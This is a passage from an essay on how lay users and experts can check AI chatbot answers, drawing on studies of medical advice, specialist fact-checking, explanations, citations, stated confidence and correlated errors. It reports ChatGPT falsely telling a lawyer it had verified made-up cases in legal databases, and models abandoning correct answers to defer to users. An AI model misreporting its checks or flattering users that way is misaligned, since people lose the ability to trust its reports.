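The sixth line is different because lay users may be able to check it later. Goldman's example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. In 2000 only an astronomer could tell whether the prediction was true, but on the day anyone there will be able to. So whether a statement is esoteric or exoteric depends on the position of the person assessing it, and can change over time.

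Goldman explains how lay people can recognise expertise without acquiring it. A driver who doesn't know what is wrong with a car can still see that it starts after a mechanic repairs it. If the mechanic does this repeatedly, luck is a poor explanation, since most faults have many possible remedies but few that work. Such a track record is one of five sources of evidence about experts that Goldman discusses, and he thinks it may be the best.

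The same reasoning applies to a chatbot whenever users can see whether its advice worked. A lay user who asks why the printer has stopped, follows the instructions and gets a printed page has checked the answer as well as any engineer could. Medical advice is harder to check this way, because many complaints go away without treatment. Goldman allows for this by requiring that the treated system recover faster than untreated ones, which a single patient cannot observe.

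Tax is even worse, because mistakes in a return can go unnoticed. In CPA Practice Advisor's *People Are Using AI to Do Their Taxes*, an accountant says such mistakes usually come to light when the tax authority makes an inquiry, when people begin to suspect that they have underpaid, or when they pay for a one-off review of a return they have already prepared. By then the user may owe money. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), an office within the US tax authority, reminds people that they are responsible for what is on their returns, whatever software they used. Users can add what they learn to their record of how the AI has performed and use it in next year's decision, but they learn it too late to help them decide whether to file this year's claim.

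### How people fare with a medical chatbot

A user who does not know which facts matter may cause a good system to give a poor answer, before there is anything to check. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) measured how much accuracy people lose in this and other ways, using an experiment with 1,298 participants in the United Kingdom.

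Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden and very severe headache, and agreed on the best of five courses of action for each, from looking after oneself at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the scenarios, listed the conditions each patient might have. Participants imagined that they were the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a web search or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

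The researchers also gave the full scenarios to the models directly, and searched the conversations with participants for any mention of a relevant condition.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right course of action when working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
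| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used these models did far worse than the models had done alone. With every model, participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of their responses and gave the right course of action in fewer than 44.2 per cent. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

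Accuracy fell at two points. When participants described the case, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69 per cent of conversations, compared with 95 per cent when the models had the whole scenario. Participants then left roughly half of those relevant conditions out of their final responses. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were right, while 38.7 per cent of the conditions that participants finally listed were right. Choosing at random from the models' suggestions would have done nearly as well, so participants had very little ability to tell the good suggestions from the bad.

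Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those 16 the missing symptoms came up later. The models were responsible for some failures. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. One participant held back a detail and used it later to test the condition the model had suggested. This check needs no medical training to carry out, but the detail has to fit some conditions and not others.

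Schmidt and Blatt argued from examples that a system can be more reliable than the people who use it, and this experiment provides measurements. It also shows that testing a system alone reveals little about how its users will perform. The models sometimes scored above 80 per cent on standard medical exam questions that matched scenarios where participants using them scored below 20 per cent. When a second language model played the patient in place of the participants, the results were better than those of real people, and the simulated scores for naming conditions were unrelated to the human ones.

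The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, using models from that year. Current models would probably name a relevant condition in nearly every scenario if they had all the details. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether such progress would help real users or only widen the gap between what the model can do alone and what people get from it. A paper from August 2026, *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, still relies on their result. It places the failure before the patient asks the question, when a doctor would take a history. In an older study it describes, doctors had already reached the eventually accepted diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients after reading the referral letter and taking the history. This suggests that newer systems could do better by asking the patient questions before answering.

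Most tests of more recent systems leave out the patient. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes advised less urgent care than the patient needed. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), another team found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, made this mistake in 51.6 per cent of clear emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues in reply that the form of the test accounts for part of such failures. This dispute concerns the accuracy of the system, but Bean and colleagues' participants went wrong even with systems that had the right answer available.

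Some medical training may make a large difference. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked through cases with or without a language model. They ranked the correct diagnosis first in 77.5 per cent of cases with the model and 32.4 per cent without it. Medical students know which symptoms to report and have some idea which suggestions are absurd. But the cases and models differed from those in the Bean study, so the contrast is only weak evidence that the students' knowledge helped.

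### Specialists miss errors too

Experts are better placed than lay users to check an AI system's output, but their verdicts are less dependable than the invented bookkeeper, who catches eight or nine errors in ten, may suggest. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested how well specialists could check long research reports by AI agents that search the web and combine what they find. The specialists were doctoral students who had published research in their fields, which included public health, control theory and environmental engineering. Each wrote six questions about their field and, from the resulting reports, picked the three they felt most confident they could check.

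To measure the specialists' accuracy, the researchers hid claims with known answers among the others. These made up a quarter of the total. The researchers made most of them by altering a true sentence from a report, for example by reversing cause and effect, attributing a finding to the wrong source or dropping a qualification. The rest were narrow claims that the cited source plainly supported. The specialists knew about the hidden tests and knew that their full pay depended on passing them. Without AI help, they judged 60.8 per cent of the hidden claims correctly and reported high confidence.

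That figure is easy to misread because 120 of the 143 hidden claims were planted errors, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84 per cent. The specialists judged about 87 claims correctly. If they accepted nine in ten of the true claims, they caught about 55 per cent of the errors. Even if all 87 correct judgements were on false claims, they caught only 73 per cent. The same people would have scored higher on an ordinary batch of claims, most of them true. Among the claims that the researchers had not altered, 27 per cent were unsupported. With that proportion, a checker who accepts 90 per cent of true claims and catches 55 per cent of false ones is right about four times in five. But such a checker still misses 45 per cent of the errors, which matters more to someone relying on the checks.

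The specialists did much better when they judged disagreements with an AI agent. In later rounds, an agent checked the same claims and had to give evidence wherever it disagreed with the specialist's verdict. The specialist then decided who was right, knowing that either could be wrong. After three rounds with successively stronger agents, accuracy on the hidden claims had risen to 90.9 per cent.

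The first of these rounds, which brought accuracy to about 80 per cent, shows how this happened:

- On 40 of the hidden claims the specialist had been wrong and the agent was right. The specialist accepted the correction on 32 and kept the wrong verdict on 8.
- On 23 claims the specialist had been right and the agent was wrong. The specialist held firm on 19 and gave in on 4.
- On 16 claims both were wrong, and all 16 stayed wrong.

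An agent that disagrees with a specialist can draw attention to an error the specialist missed, but an error they both miss gives neither a reason to look again.

The study included no lay people, so it did not measure how many errors they would have caught. It also does not show that an ordinary user with a second AI system could reach 90 per cent, because the gain depended on specialists who could follow technical evidence and who usually refused to be talked out of a correct verdict. A lay user who sees two systems disagree about the laptop learns that at least one of them is wrong, which is valuable, but may be unable to tell which. The study does undermine the assumption that an expert's approval is enough to show that an answer is correct. "My bookkeeper looked at it and found nothing wrong" is good evidence only if the bookkeeper catches most errors of that type.

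The type of error matters because expertise is narrow. In a trial run, Huang and colleagues found that researchers who specialised in one way of training language models were slower and made more mistakes when they checked a report on a neighbouring technique. A second checker from a slightly different field often deferred to the first, which increased agreement but not accuracy. Attention was also a problem, because one difficult claim could take hours to check and a report could contain hundreds of claims. A bookkeeper who glances through an AI-written tax return at the end of the day may do worse than the specialists did.

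Other tests also found that experts miss some AI errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts on teaching caught 44 per cent of the errors that researchers had planted in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the correct ratings. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), doctors whose initial answer was right kept it in 64.6 per cent of cases after seeing a model's wrong advice, though that share varied greatly depending on whether the advice included a citation. The scientists who worked with Martin-Boyle and colleagues readily noticed incorrect and incomplete answers but overlooked subtle fabrications and faulty citations, even in answers about their own papers. A checklist of error types helped them notice these.

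### Comparing experts with novices

Detection rates from separate studies cannot show how large an advantage specialists have over lay people in catching errors, because the studies used different tasks. In *But it sounded confident*, 115 people judged medical advice from a chatbot, some of it inaccurate. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) used general questions that fewer than half of the people in a trial run had answered correctly.

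| Source | Who checked what | Wrong answers recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Specialists, claims in their own field | At most 73% |
| *EduPanel* | Experts, ratings of teaching videos | 44% |
| *But it sounded confident* | Chatbot users, medical advice | Often above 40%, up to 76.5% |
| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* | Study participants, hard questions | 21.8% |

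These detection rates reflect the difficulty of the errors at least as much as people's skill. Members of the public caught bad medical advice about as often as specialists caught errors in their own fields, but the specialists had to find a missing qualification in a technical report, and some of the bad medical advice was presumably easier to recognise.

In the last row, where answers came without sources or explanations, participants agreed with 67.2 per cent of the right answers and 78.2 per cent of the wrong ones. Because they accepted wrong answers more readily than right ones, their approval counts slightly against an answer. In the terms used earlier for correcting a track record, *s* + *d* is 0.89, which is below 1. The researchers warn that this is probably due to the questions they chose and does not hold in general. Still, a whole group of people can be misled in this way, and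 people most need help with misleading questions.

A fair comparison of experts and lay users would have to give both groups the same AI answers. The closest is *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), a study of people taking a test with an AI assistant. Experts mostly used the assistant to confirm what they already thought, whereas novices turned to it when they did not know the answer. Experts were more likely to recognise and ignore information the assistant had made up, which novices often failed to do. This finding is qualitative, so there is no detection rate for either group. Novices' questions were also longer and contained more jargon, in part because novices tended to copy the wording of the exam. A system that inferred expertise from vocabulary would therefore tend to mistake novices for experts.

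A larger body of research examines whether experts and novices follow AI advice, not whether they can tell good advice from bad. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that novices tend to accept too much advice, while experts tend to reject too much, including advice better than their own judgement. In medicine, however, the review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found mixed results in the ten studies that examined how expertise affected clinicians' use of AI advice. On performance, nine studies found that AI helped experts and non-experts about equally, six that it helped non-experts more, and two that it helped experts more.

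Experts and lay users can benefit equally from an AI system while differing greatly in their ability to check its answers, because someone who knows little gains a good deal from a mostly accurate system even if they accept everything it says. That benefit is a reason for lay users to use the system, but not a reason to trust their judgments of it.

### Better systems make errors that are harder to see

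As AI systems improve, they make fewer mistakes, but Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found evidence in *Variation in Verification* that each remaining mistake becomes harder to spot. The researchers had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge one another's solutions without seeing the correct answers. Judges recognised correct solutions well whichever model had written them, but they caught wrong solutions much less often when the writer was a stronger model. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68 per cent of the wrong mathematical solutions by a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17 per cent of those by a much stronger one, Qwen3-32B.

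The researchers attribute the difference to the type of mistake. Weak models contradict themselves or make obvious slips, while a strong model may overlook a case near the beginning and then reason consistently from there, so that the solution reads well throughout. The difference can't be explained by stronger models failing only on harder problems, because the comparison used problems on which every model had produced at least one wrong solution.

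The effect can be large enough to cancel the benefit of a better system. Suppose an older system gets 20 of 100 answers wrong and the user catches 68 per cent of the errors, so about 6 get through. A newer system gets only 10 wrong, but the user catches 17 per cent, so about 8 get through. If the user accepts all the correct answers in both cases, system reliability rises from 80 to 90 per cent, while user-system reliability falls from about 94 to 92. At these detection rates, the user is better off only if the newer system makes fewer than about two-fifths as many errors as the older one. A system with 5 wrong answers would meet this condition, and about 4 of them would get through.

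All the checkers in the study were language models, none of them recent, and the effect may be smaller in people. A bookkeeper who works out the tax before reading the answer does not depend on how well the answer reads. The models often worked out their own solution for comparison too, but on hard problems this led them to reject correct answers because their own solution was wrong. Still, the proposed mechanism should apply to people who judge by reading alone, as most lay users do. They notice a sum that does not add up or a paragraph that contradicts the one before, and they have no signs of error to notice once a system stops making such slips.

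A test with planted errors should use mistakes the current system has made. Mistakes from a model from two years ago would probably overstate how well lay users can spot the current system's errors.

### Checks that need no expertise

Lay users can verify some answers themselves because the check is mechanical. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 works. When checking an answer is this much easier than finding it, the user doesn't need to know how the system arrived at it, how good the system is in general, or anything about the subject.

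If users can easily check every answer of a certain type, they hardly need to claim that the system is reliable for such answers. They can defend each belief by pointing to the check, and a bad system wastes only their time. How far this helps depends on how much of what people ask about can be checked this way. In the laptop answer, the arithmetic and the quotation can be, and both show what such a check does not settle.

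Arithmetic is the simplest case, provided that the user does the sum. Reading through someone else's working is much less effective. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, gave 125 people worked solutions to school arithmetic problems and asked them to find the faulty step, if there was one. Most of the solutions contained an error. The problems required no special training, but participants succeeded only 73.5 per cent of the time when the solution was set out as ordinary text, and 85.6 per cent when they saw a diagram of the steps. A lay user who types 500 × 0.5 × 0.2 into a calculator does better than one who only reads the line, although the sum can be correct even when the rule behind it is wrong.

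To check a quotation, the user opens the page and searches for the sentence. If it is missing, the system has probably invented it or taken it from somewhere else. If it is there, the user knows that the tax authority wrote those words, but not whether the page is current, whether it applies to the self-employed, or whether the next paragraph withdraws what the sentence allows. A lay user can easily read the next paragraph, and it is worth taking a minute to do so.

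Users can check a program by running it. Suppose a lay user asks for a spreadsheet formula that adds up the year's business purchases. Checking that the formula produces a number is a very weak test. A better test is to run it on ten purchases the user has already added by hand and compare the totals, which requires no knowledge of formulas. But this test covers only those ten purchases. If the formula leaves out purchases made on 31 December and none of the ten falls on that date, the test will miss the error.

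### What a machine-checked proof leaves to trust

A mathematical proof covers every case, whereas a test on ten purchases is only weak evidence about the eleventh. Proofs used to be a clear example of something that only experts could check. With a proof checker such as Lean, the author writes both the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and a program confirms that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The program checks every step to the same standard, however elegant the argument. This removes the main difficulty with strong systems, whose errors are hard to see because the surrounding argument reads so well.

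Given the files for a Lean proof that VP ≠ VNP, a person with no mathematics beyond school could install Lean, run it on them and see whether it accepts the proof. VP ≠ VNP is a statement in theoretical computer science that dates from the late 1970s. It concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. It implies that any method for calculating the permanent of every such table using only additions and multiplications needs a number of operations that grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

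That person would still be trusting several things, including Lean itself and the computer it runs on. People have good grounds for this, because a small central part of Lean does the final checking and many others use and inspect it. That person would also be trusting that the proof makes no hidden assumptions. An author can add an assumption or leave a gap with a placeholder, but someone who knows to ask Lean for a list of everything the theorem depends on can rule this out.

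The last item, that the formal statement means what it was intended to mean, is the hardest for a lay person to verify. Lean checks that the proof establishes the statement in the file, but it cannot check that this is the statement mathematicians have in mind. To state VP ≠ VNP formally, someone has to define what counts as a method of calculation and how to count its operations. If they accidentally left multiplication out of the permitted operations, the theorem would be true for a trivial reason, since nobody can calculate a permanent by addition alone except for the smallest possible table. Lean would still accept a proof of it, and the name at the top of the file would be the same.

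An expert can rule out such a slip by reading the statement and the definitions it uses, which is usually far less work than reading the proof. The statement is semantically esoteric to lay people, meaning that they do not understand its terms. They can verify that the file contains a valid proof, but they must rely on mathematicians to tell them what it proves.

A similar check on the laptop answer would need a formal version of the tax rules. If the tax authority published its rules on equipment as a program, the lay user could enter the price, the date and the share of use for work, and compare the result with the chatbot's answer. They could then check the fifth line, about deducting the whole amount this year, without knowing the exceptions. They would be relying on the authority's programmers to have translated the law correctly, and on their own understanding of what the form means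 by "use for work".

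## Signals in the answer, and asking an AI to vouch for it

Without an official program that applies the tax rules, the lay user has to rely on signs in the answer itself. The answer may sound professional, give reasons, link to a page and express confidence. People judge one another by signs like these every day, often successfully.

A sign is useful only if it appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones, and its usefulness depends on the ratio of the two frequencies. Suppose a system gets 90 per cent of a type of question right, so the odds that an answer is right are 9 to 1. If a sign appears with 80 per cent of the right answers and 40 per cent of the wrong ones, the ratio is 2, and seeing the sign raises the odds to 18 to 1, or about 94.7 per cent. If it appears with 95 per cent of both, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 9 to 1. To rely on the laptop claim, the lay user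 needs a 95 per cent chance that it is right, or odds of 19 to 1, which requires a sign with a ratio of at least about 2.1.

### Authority and expert style

An accountant's word carries authority because a professional body has tested the accountant, and because clients and regulators can punish bad advice. Magnus argues that a chatbot cannot be an authority. He calls what it produces "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense, meaning speech produced without concern for whether it is true. On his account, a chatbot has a model of how people talk about the world but no model of the world itself, so an instruction to answer truthfully is just more text for it to continue. He imagines a language model trained on records of chess games and conversations about chess. It might play a decent game, but sometimes it would make an illegal move or tell a story about Bobby Fischer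 instead of making a move.

Part of this argument is out of date. Magnus last revised it in May 2024, and he assumed that genuine quotation requires looking things up, which a model trained on text does not do. Many chatbots now search the web as they answer and can copy from the pages they retrieve. His point about indifference to truth also matters less than it seems, because something can be informative without caring about truth, as a thermometer is. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal states contain well-calibrated information about whether their answers are accurate.

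The product's name is still a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right. Unlike an accountant's licence, which covers only accountancy, the name "ChatGPT" appears above answers on every subject, whether they are right or wrong.

Style has the same weakness. A reader who knows little physics can often tell that a writer knows a lot, because the writer sounds like a physicist. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans use the term "interactional expertise" for proficiency in the language of a subject. Some people have it without much real knowledge, but most people who learn to talk like a physicist also learn some physics. Magnus points out that this link doesn't hold for language models, because they learn to write like experts whether or not the content is right. Web search has not changed that. A wrong answer about the laptop comes in the same measured prose as a right one,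 so the ratio is close to 1.

### Plausible content

If a colleague sincerely says something plausible and little depends on it, that is often reason enough to believe it, partly because people usually give some warning when they are guessing. Magnus thinks that readers can reject a chatbot's answer because it is absurd, but cannot accept one just because it sounds sensible, since a chatbot produces guesses and reports in the same way. For example, a reader can reject an answer that says the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis is named after somebody called Popper.

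Common sense can also expose some wrong answers about tax. If the system told the lay user that a 500-dollar laptop would save them 600 dollars in tax, they would know something was wrong. But many tax rules are conventions that could easily have been different. Deducting the business share of the laptop's cost this year sounds as sensible as spreading it over five years, so common sense does not help the lay user choose between them.

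Current systems sometimes warn that they are unsure, so Magnus's claim that they never distinguish a guess from a report is out of date. These warnings may not appear where they are needed, though.

### Explanations

People who are wrong often have trouble explaining themselves, and a listener may notice. A language model can produce a fluent explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. It can also give a bad reason for a right answer. In one experiment, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together have the same velocity afterwards, but it gave the reason that collisions conserve velocity, when they actually conserve momentum.

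That experiment comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). In it, 301 people in the United States read answers from three models and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions from school and professional exams, and GPT-4o mini had answered trivia questions. Most participants lacked expertise in the subjects, so they had to rely on the explanations. The researchers also recorded the probability that each model assigned internally to its answer, which participants did not see.

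The calibration gap is the difference between how closely people's confidence matched the models' accuracy and how closely the models' internal probabilities matched it. People did much worse, and on the exam questions this was mainly because they overestimated the models' accuracy. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well the two measures separated right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal probability was higher for the right one 75 to 78 per cent of the time, while people's confidence was higher for the right one only 59 to 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

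In a second experiment, longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. The long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, while the shortest replies gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it, in about nine words. People ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54 per cent of the time with the long explanations and 57 per cent with the shortest replies, a difference small enough to be chance.

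These models are old, and a newer one might explain itself better. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, proposed a measure for this, which they call error verifiability. It starts by sorting answers into four groups:

- right answers that a rater accepts after seeing only the answer;
- right answers that the rater rejects;
- wrong answers that the rater rejects;
- wrong answers that the rater accepts.

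Raters then judge the answers again with the model's justification in front of them. If *v*₁ to *v*₄ are the shares of correct verdicts in the four groups, the balanced verifiability score is

*v*_bal = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *v*₃ + *v*₄)/4.

A rater who accepts everything gets 1, 1, 0 and 0, for a score of 0.5. Without the balancing, the same rater would score 90 per cent on a system that is right 90 per cent of the time, despite never catching an error.

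Zhu and colleagues tested this on 19 undergraduates with 40 competition mathematics problems. Each student judged eight answers without justifications and eight with them. They were right 83.6 per cent of the time without the justifications and 80.9 per cent with them. The difference is four judgements out of 152, so the study is better evidence that justifications did not help than that they did harm. The students had passed a placement test and could work on the problems themselves. Language models that had to judge at once, without working anything out, improved from 55.0 to 84.8 per cent when they saw the justifications. An explanation may therefore help a reader who can follow the steps but has not done them. A mathematical explanation can show every step, but the laptop answer depends on no exception applying, which a reader cannot check by following the explanation.

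Language models acted as the raters for the rest of the research, after showing moderate agreement with the students. The researchers followed two small open models, Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2, through four stages of training. Accuracy rose by as much as 56 percentage points, but verifiability hardly changed and sometimes fell. It fell during preference training, which teaches a model to produce the kind of answer that judges prefer. Before this stage, raters who read Tulu's justifications on school arithmetic caught 71.7 per cent of the wrong answers they had accepted from the answer alone. Afterwards they caught 60.2 per cent. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes every explanation more fluent and so removes clues to the errors.

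Among seven models, including Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3, the most accurate tended to have some of the lowest verifiability scores. This fits the earlier finding that AI judges catch fewer of the errors made by stronger models.

Rewriting the explanations in numbered steps or simpler language did not reliably help, and on school arithmetic it made things worse for all three models tested. Two other methods did help:

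- For mathematics, a model compared the answer with several alternative answers to the same problem and rewrote the explanation to point out where they diverged. This raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08.
- For factual questions, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked each claim in the explanation, and the rewritten version flagged any that looked wrong. This raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09, from a starting point of between 0.63 and 0.69.

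Both methods add information that was not in the original explanation, whereas asking the system to explain itself more clearly does not. A lay user can do something similar by checking each factual claim against the tax authority's pages, which are a better source than a second model.

### Citations

An author who cites a source risks embarrassment if readers look it up and find that it doesn't support the claim. This risk keeps most authors fairly honest, even though few readers check. A chatbot doesn't face this risk, and its users seldom check either. Clark and colleagues describe an experiment in which even random citations raised people's trust.

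They model a citation as a chain from the claim to a source, and from the source to evidence that supports the claim. The chain can break because the source doesn't exist, the user can't open it, or it doesn't support the claim. Searching the web makes nonexistent sources less likely but does little to prevent citations that don't support the claim. Huang and colleagues had specialists check AI research reports, and unsupported claims were common.

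A system may also cite a real source that is the wrong one. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) gave models a set of earlier rulings and asked which one a court had relied on. When the right ruling was missing from the set, most of the language models chose another anyway, and some did so in more than four out of five cases. A tax system might do the same if its search found the page with the general rule but missed the page with the exceptions. Its citation would be genuine, and the lay user would find the quoted sentence on the cited page.

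A citation therefore provides little evidence until the user opens it. The evidence then comes from the tax authority's page and no longer depends on the system's reliability. Magnus asks why anyone who is going to consult traditional sources should also consult a chatbot. That was a fair question in 2023. A good answer today is that the chatbot can find the right page among thousands, and a user who then reads the page relies on the chatbot only to find it.

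### Stated confidence

Someone who is often certain and wrong loses credibility, so people have a reason to say "I'm sure" only when they are. Steyvers and colleagues tested whether such phrases help with AI answers. They prompted models to begin their answers by saying they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and people's confidence rose and fell accordingly. They then kept only the judgements in which the phrase happened to match the model's internal probability, and both the calibration gap and the discrimination gap were smaller. This was a simulation, since no participant used an assistant whose phrases always matched its internal probability, but it suggests that people would make good use of accurate signals.

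Zhu and colleagues got a less hopeful result. They ranked answers by the model's confidence, measured in three ways, and rewrote the least confident ones to sound unsure. Verifiability typically improved by less than 0.02, and in most cases the best policy was to hedge every answer or none. Their raters were language models, which may explain some of the difference, but the choice of questions probably explains more. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions across the whole range of confidence. Very few questions in the full exam set produced low confidence, so a signal that works well on their selection would have fewer low-confidence answers to flag in ordinary use.

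Users normally see neither the internal probability nor a phrase chosen to match it. They see whatever the model states, and recent tests of that have had mixed results:

- On questions that AI agents answered by finding evidence, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98 per cent confidence and was right about 82 per cent of the time, according to *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026). Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean material and slightly overconfident when the evidence was buried.
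- *ConfidenceBench* (2026) put 200 questions to 15 models. Two of them did better than the human tester on a combined measure of accuracy and calibration. But the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones.
- In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to tell a writer's age from a text. For five of them, stated confidence was no guide to which answers were right, or pointed the wrong way. It mostly reflected which model was answering.

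The largest mismatch between confidence and accuracy was in research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling. Its estimates averaged 62 per cent, and it settled 10 per cent of the conjectures. This probably exaggerates the model's general overconfidence, because letting it choose the problems favours those whose difficulty it has underestimated. But users make a similar selection whenever they act only on the answers a system gives with high confidence.

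These failures may occur partly because the confidence a model states doesn't reflect the signal in its internal states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* found the two to be almost unrelated. When the researchers adjusted the models so that stated confidence followed the internal signal, calibration error fell to between a quarter and a seventh of its original level. A company could build this adjustment into a product, but a user cannot make it from a chat window.

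A user can keep a tally of how often an AI system's confident answers turn out to be right. If the bookkeeper has checked 100 answers that came with "95 per cent sure" and 94 were right, she has reason to trust that figure for that system and that type of question. Without such a check, a lay user does not know whether answers marked "95 per cent sure" are right 95 per cent of the time or 60 per cent of the time.

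### Asking the system whether it is sure

In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers for citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had double-checked and that the cases were in legal databases. Magnus points out that ChatGPT had not consulted any database and had no way to do so.

The lawyer asked ChatGPT to confirm the cases, as a careful person would ask a human assistant. An assistant who had invented them would probably have become nervous when asked, and one who had only been careless would have gone back to look. ChatGPT's reply came from the same process that produced the cases, so the check was a form of bootstrapping, in which a source is used to confirm its own reliability.

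When a user asks whether it is sure, a current system can often run a search. Its reply is then only as reliable as the page it finds, so it is more useful to ask for the page. Challenging the system without asking for evidence can also make its answer worse. Clark and colleagues note that language models tend to defer to users, even accepting their mistakes. If the lay user writes "Are you sure? I thought I had to spread the cost", the system may apologise and change an answer that was right, so a changed answer is no better evidence of accuracy than a repeated one.

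### Asking again

Users can also ask the same question several times in fresh chats. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined how much this repetition proves, using data from 53 people on a graduate computer science course who put each question to a model 50 times. Some of the questions were multiple-choice problems in graduate-level science.

On 77 per cent of the results for the science problems, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80 per cent of its tries. These steady answers were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for its most frequent answers overall, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. When a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, was prompted to reason step by step, steadiness raised the chance of being right from 58 to 72 per cent. That ratio is about 1.9, which is still not enough for the laptop claim.

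These problems were very hard for GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, so the error rates are weak evidence of how a current model would do on a tax question. The reason for the weak result should still apply, though. A misconception that a model picked up in training will turn up in every try. Some of the consistency had nothing to do with the science, because the models favoured certain positions in the list of options.

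Repeating a question is more useful when the answers differ. If the system answers "yes" in one chat and "no" in another, the lay user can tell that one answer is wrong without knowing anything about tax.

A variation on this catches some errors that simple repetition misses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, paired claims so that exactly one of each pair was true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both has made a mistake. The lay user could ask in one chat whether the whole business share is deductible this year, and in another whether the cost has to be spread over several years. This test misses the error if the model has the rule backwards, because it will then say yes to the false claim and no to the true one, which looks the same to the user as a correct pair of answers.

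### Asking a second system

A second opinion from another doctor is valuable because the two doctors are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose two AI systems each answer 90 out of 100 yes/no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, the second system will be wrong on one of the first system's ten errors. If the second system instead repeats 60 per cent of the first's errors, it will be wrong on six of those ten questions and on four others.

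| Out of 100 questions | Independent errors | Second system repeats 60% of the first's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81 | 86 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 6 |
| One right, one wrong | 18 | 8 |
| Accuracy when they agree | 81/82 = 98.8% | 86/92 = 93.5% |

Shared errors make the systems agree more often, but they also make that agreement weaker evidence that the answer is right. The ratio used for the other signs drops from 9 to 1.6. With the laptop claim's stakes of 50 dollars against 950, acting on two agreeing answers would gain about 38 dollars on average at a ratio of 9 and lose about 15 at 1.6. It would break even if the second system repeated 44 per cent of the first's errors.

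It therefore matters how many errors real systems share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models thus tend to choose the same wrong answers, and the tendency was stronger between more accurate models. The 60 per cent in the example is a different measure, of how often the second system is wrong when the first is. (On a yes/no question, two wrong answers are always the same.)

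Later studies measured what the example needs, namely the correlation between one model being wrong and another being wrong. It is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if they coincide completely. Gorbett and colleagues give the formula for turning it into a rate of shared error. If the two error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation is *ρ*, the probability that both are wrong is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

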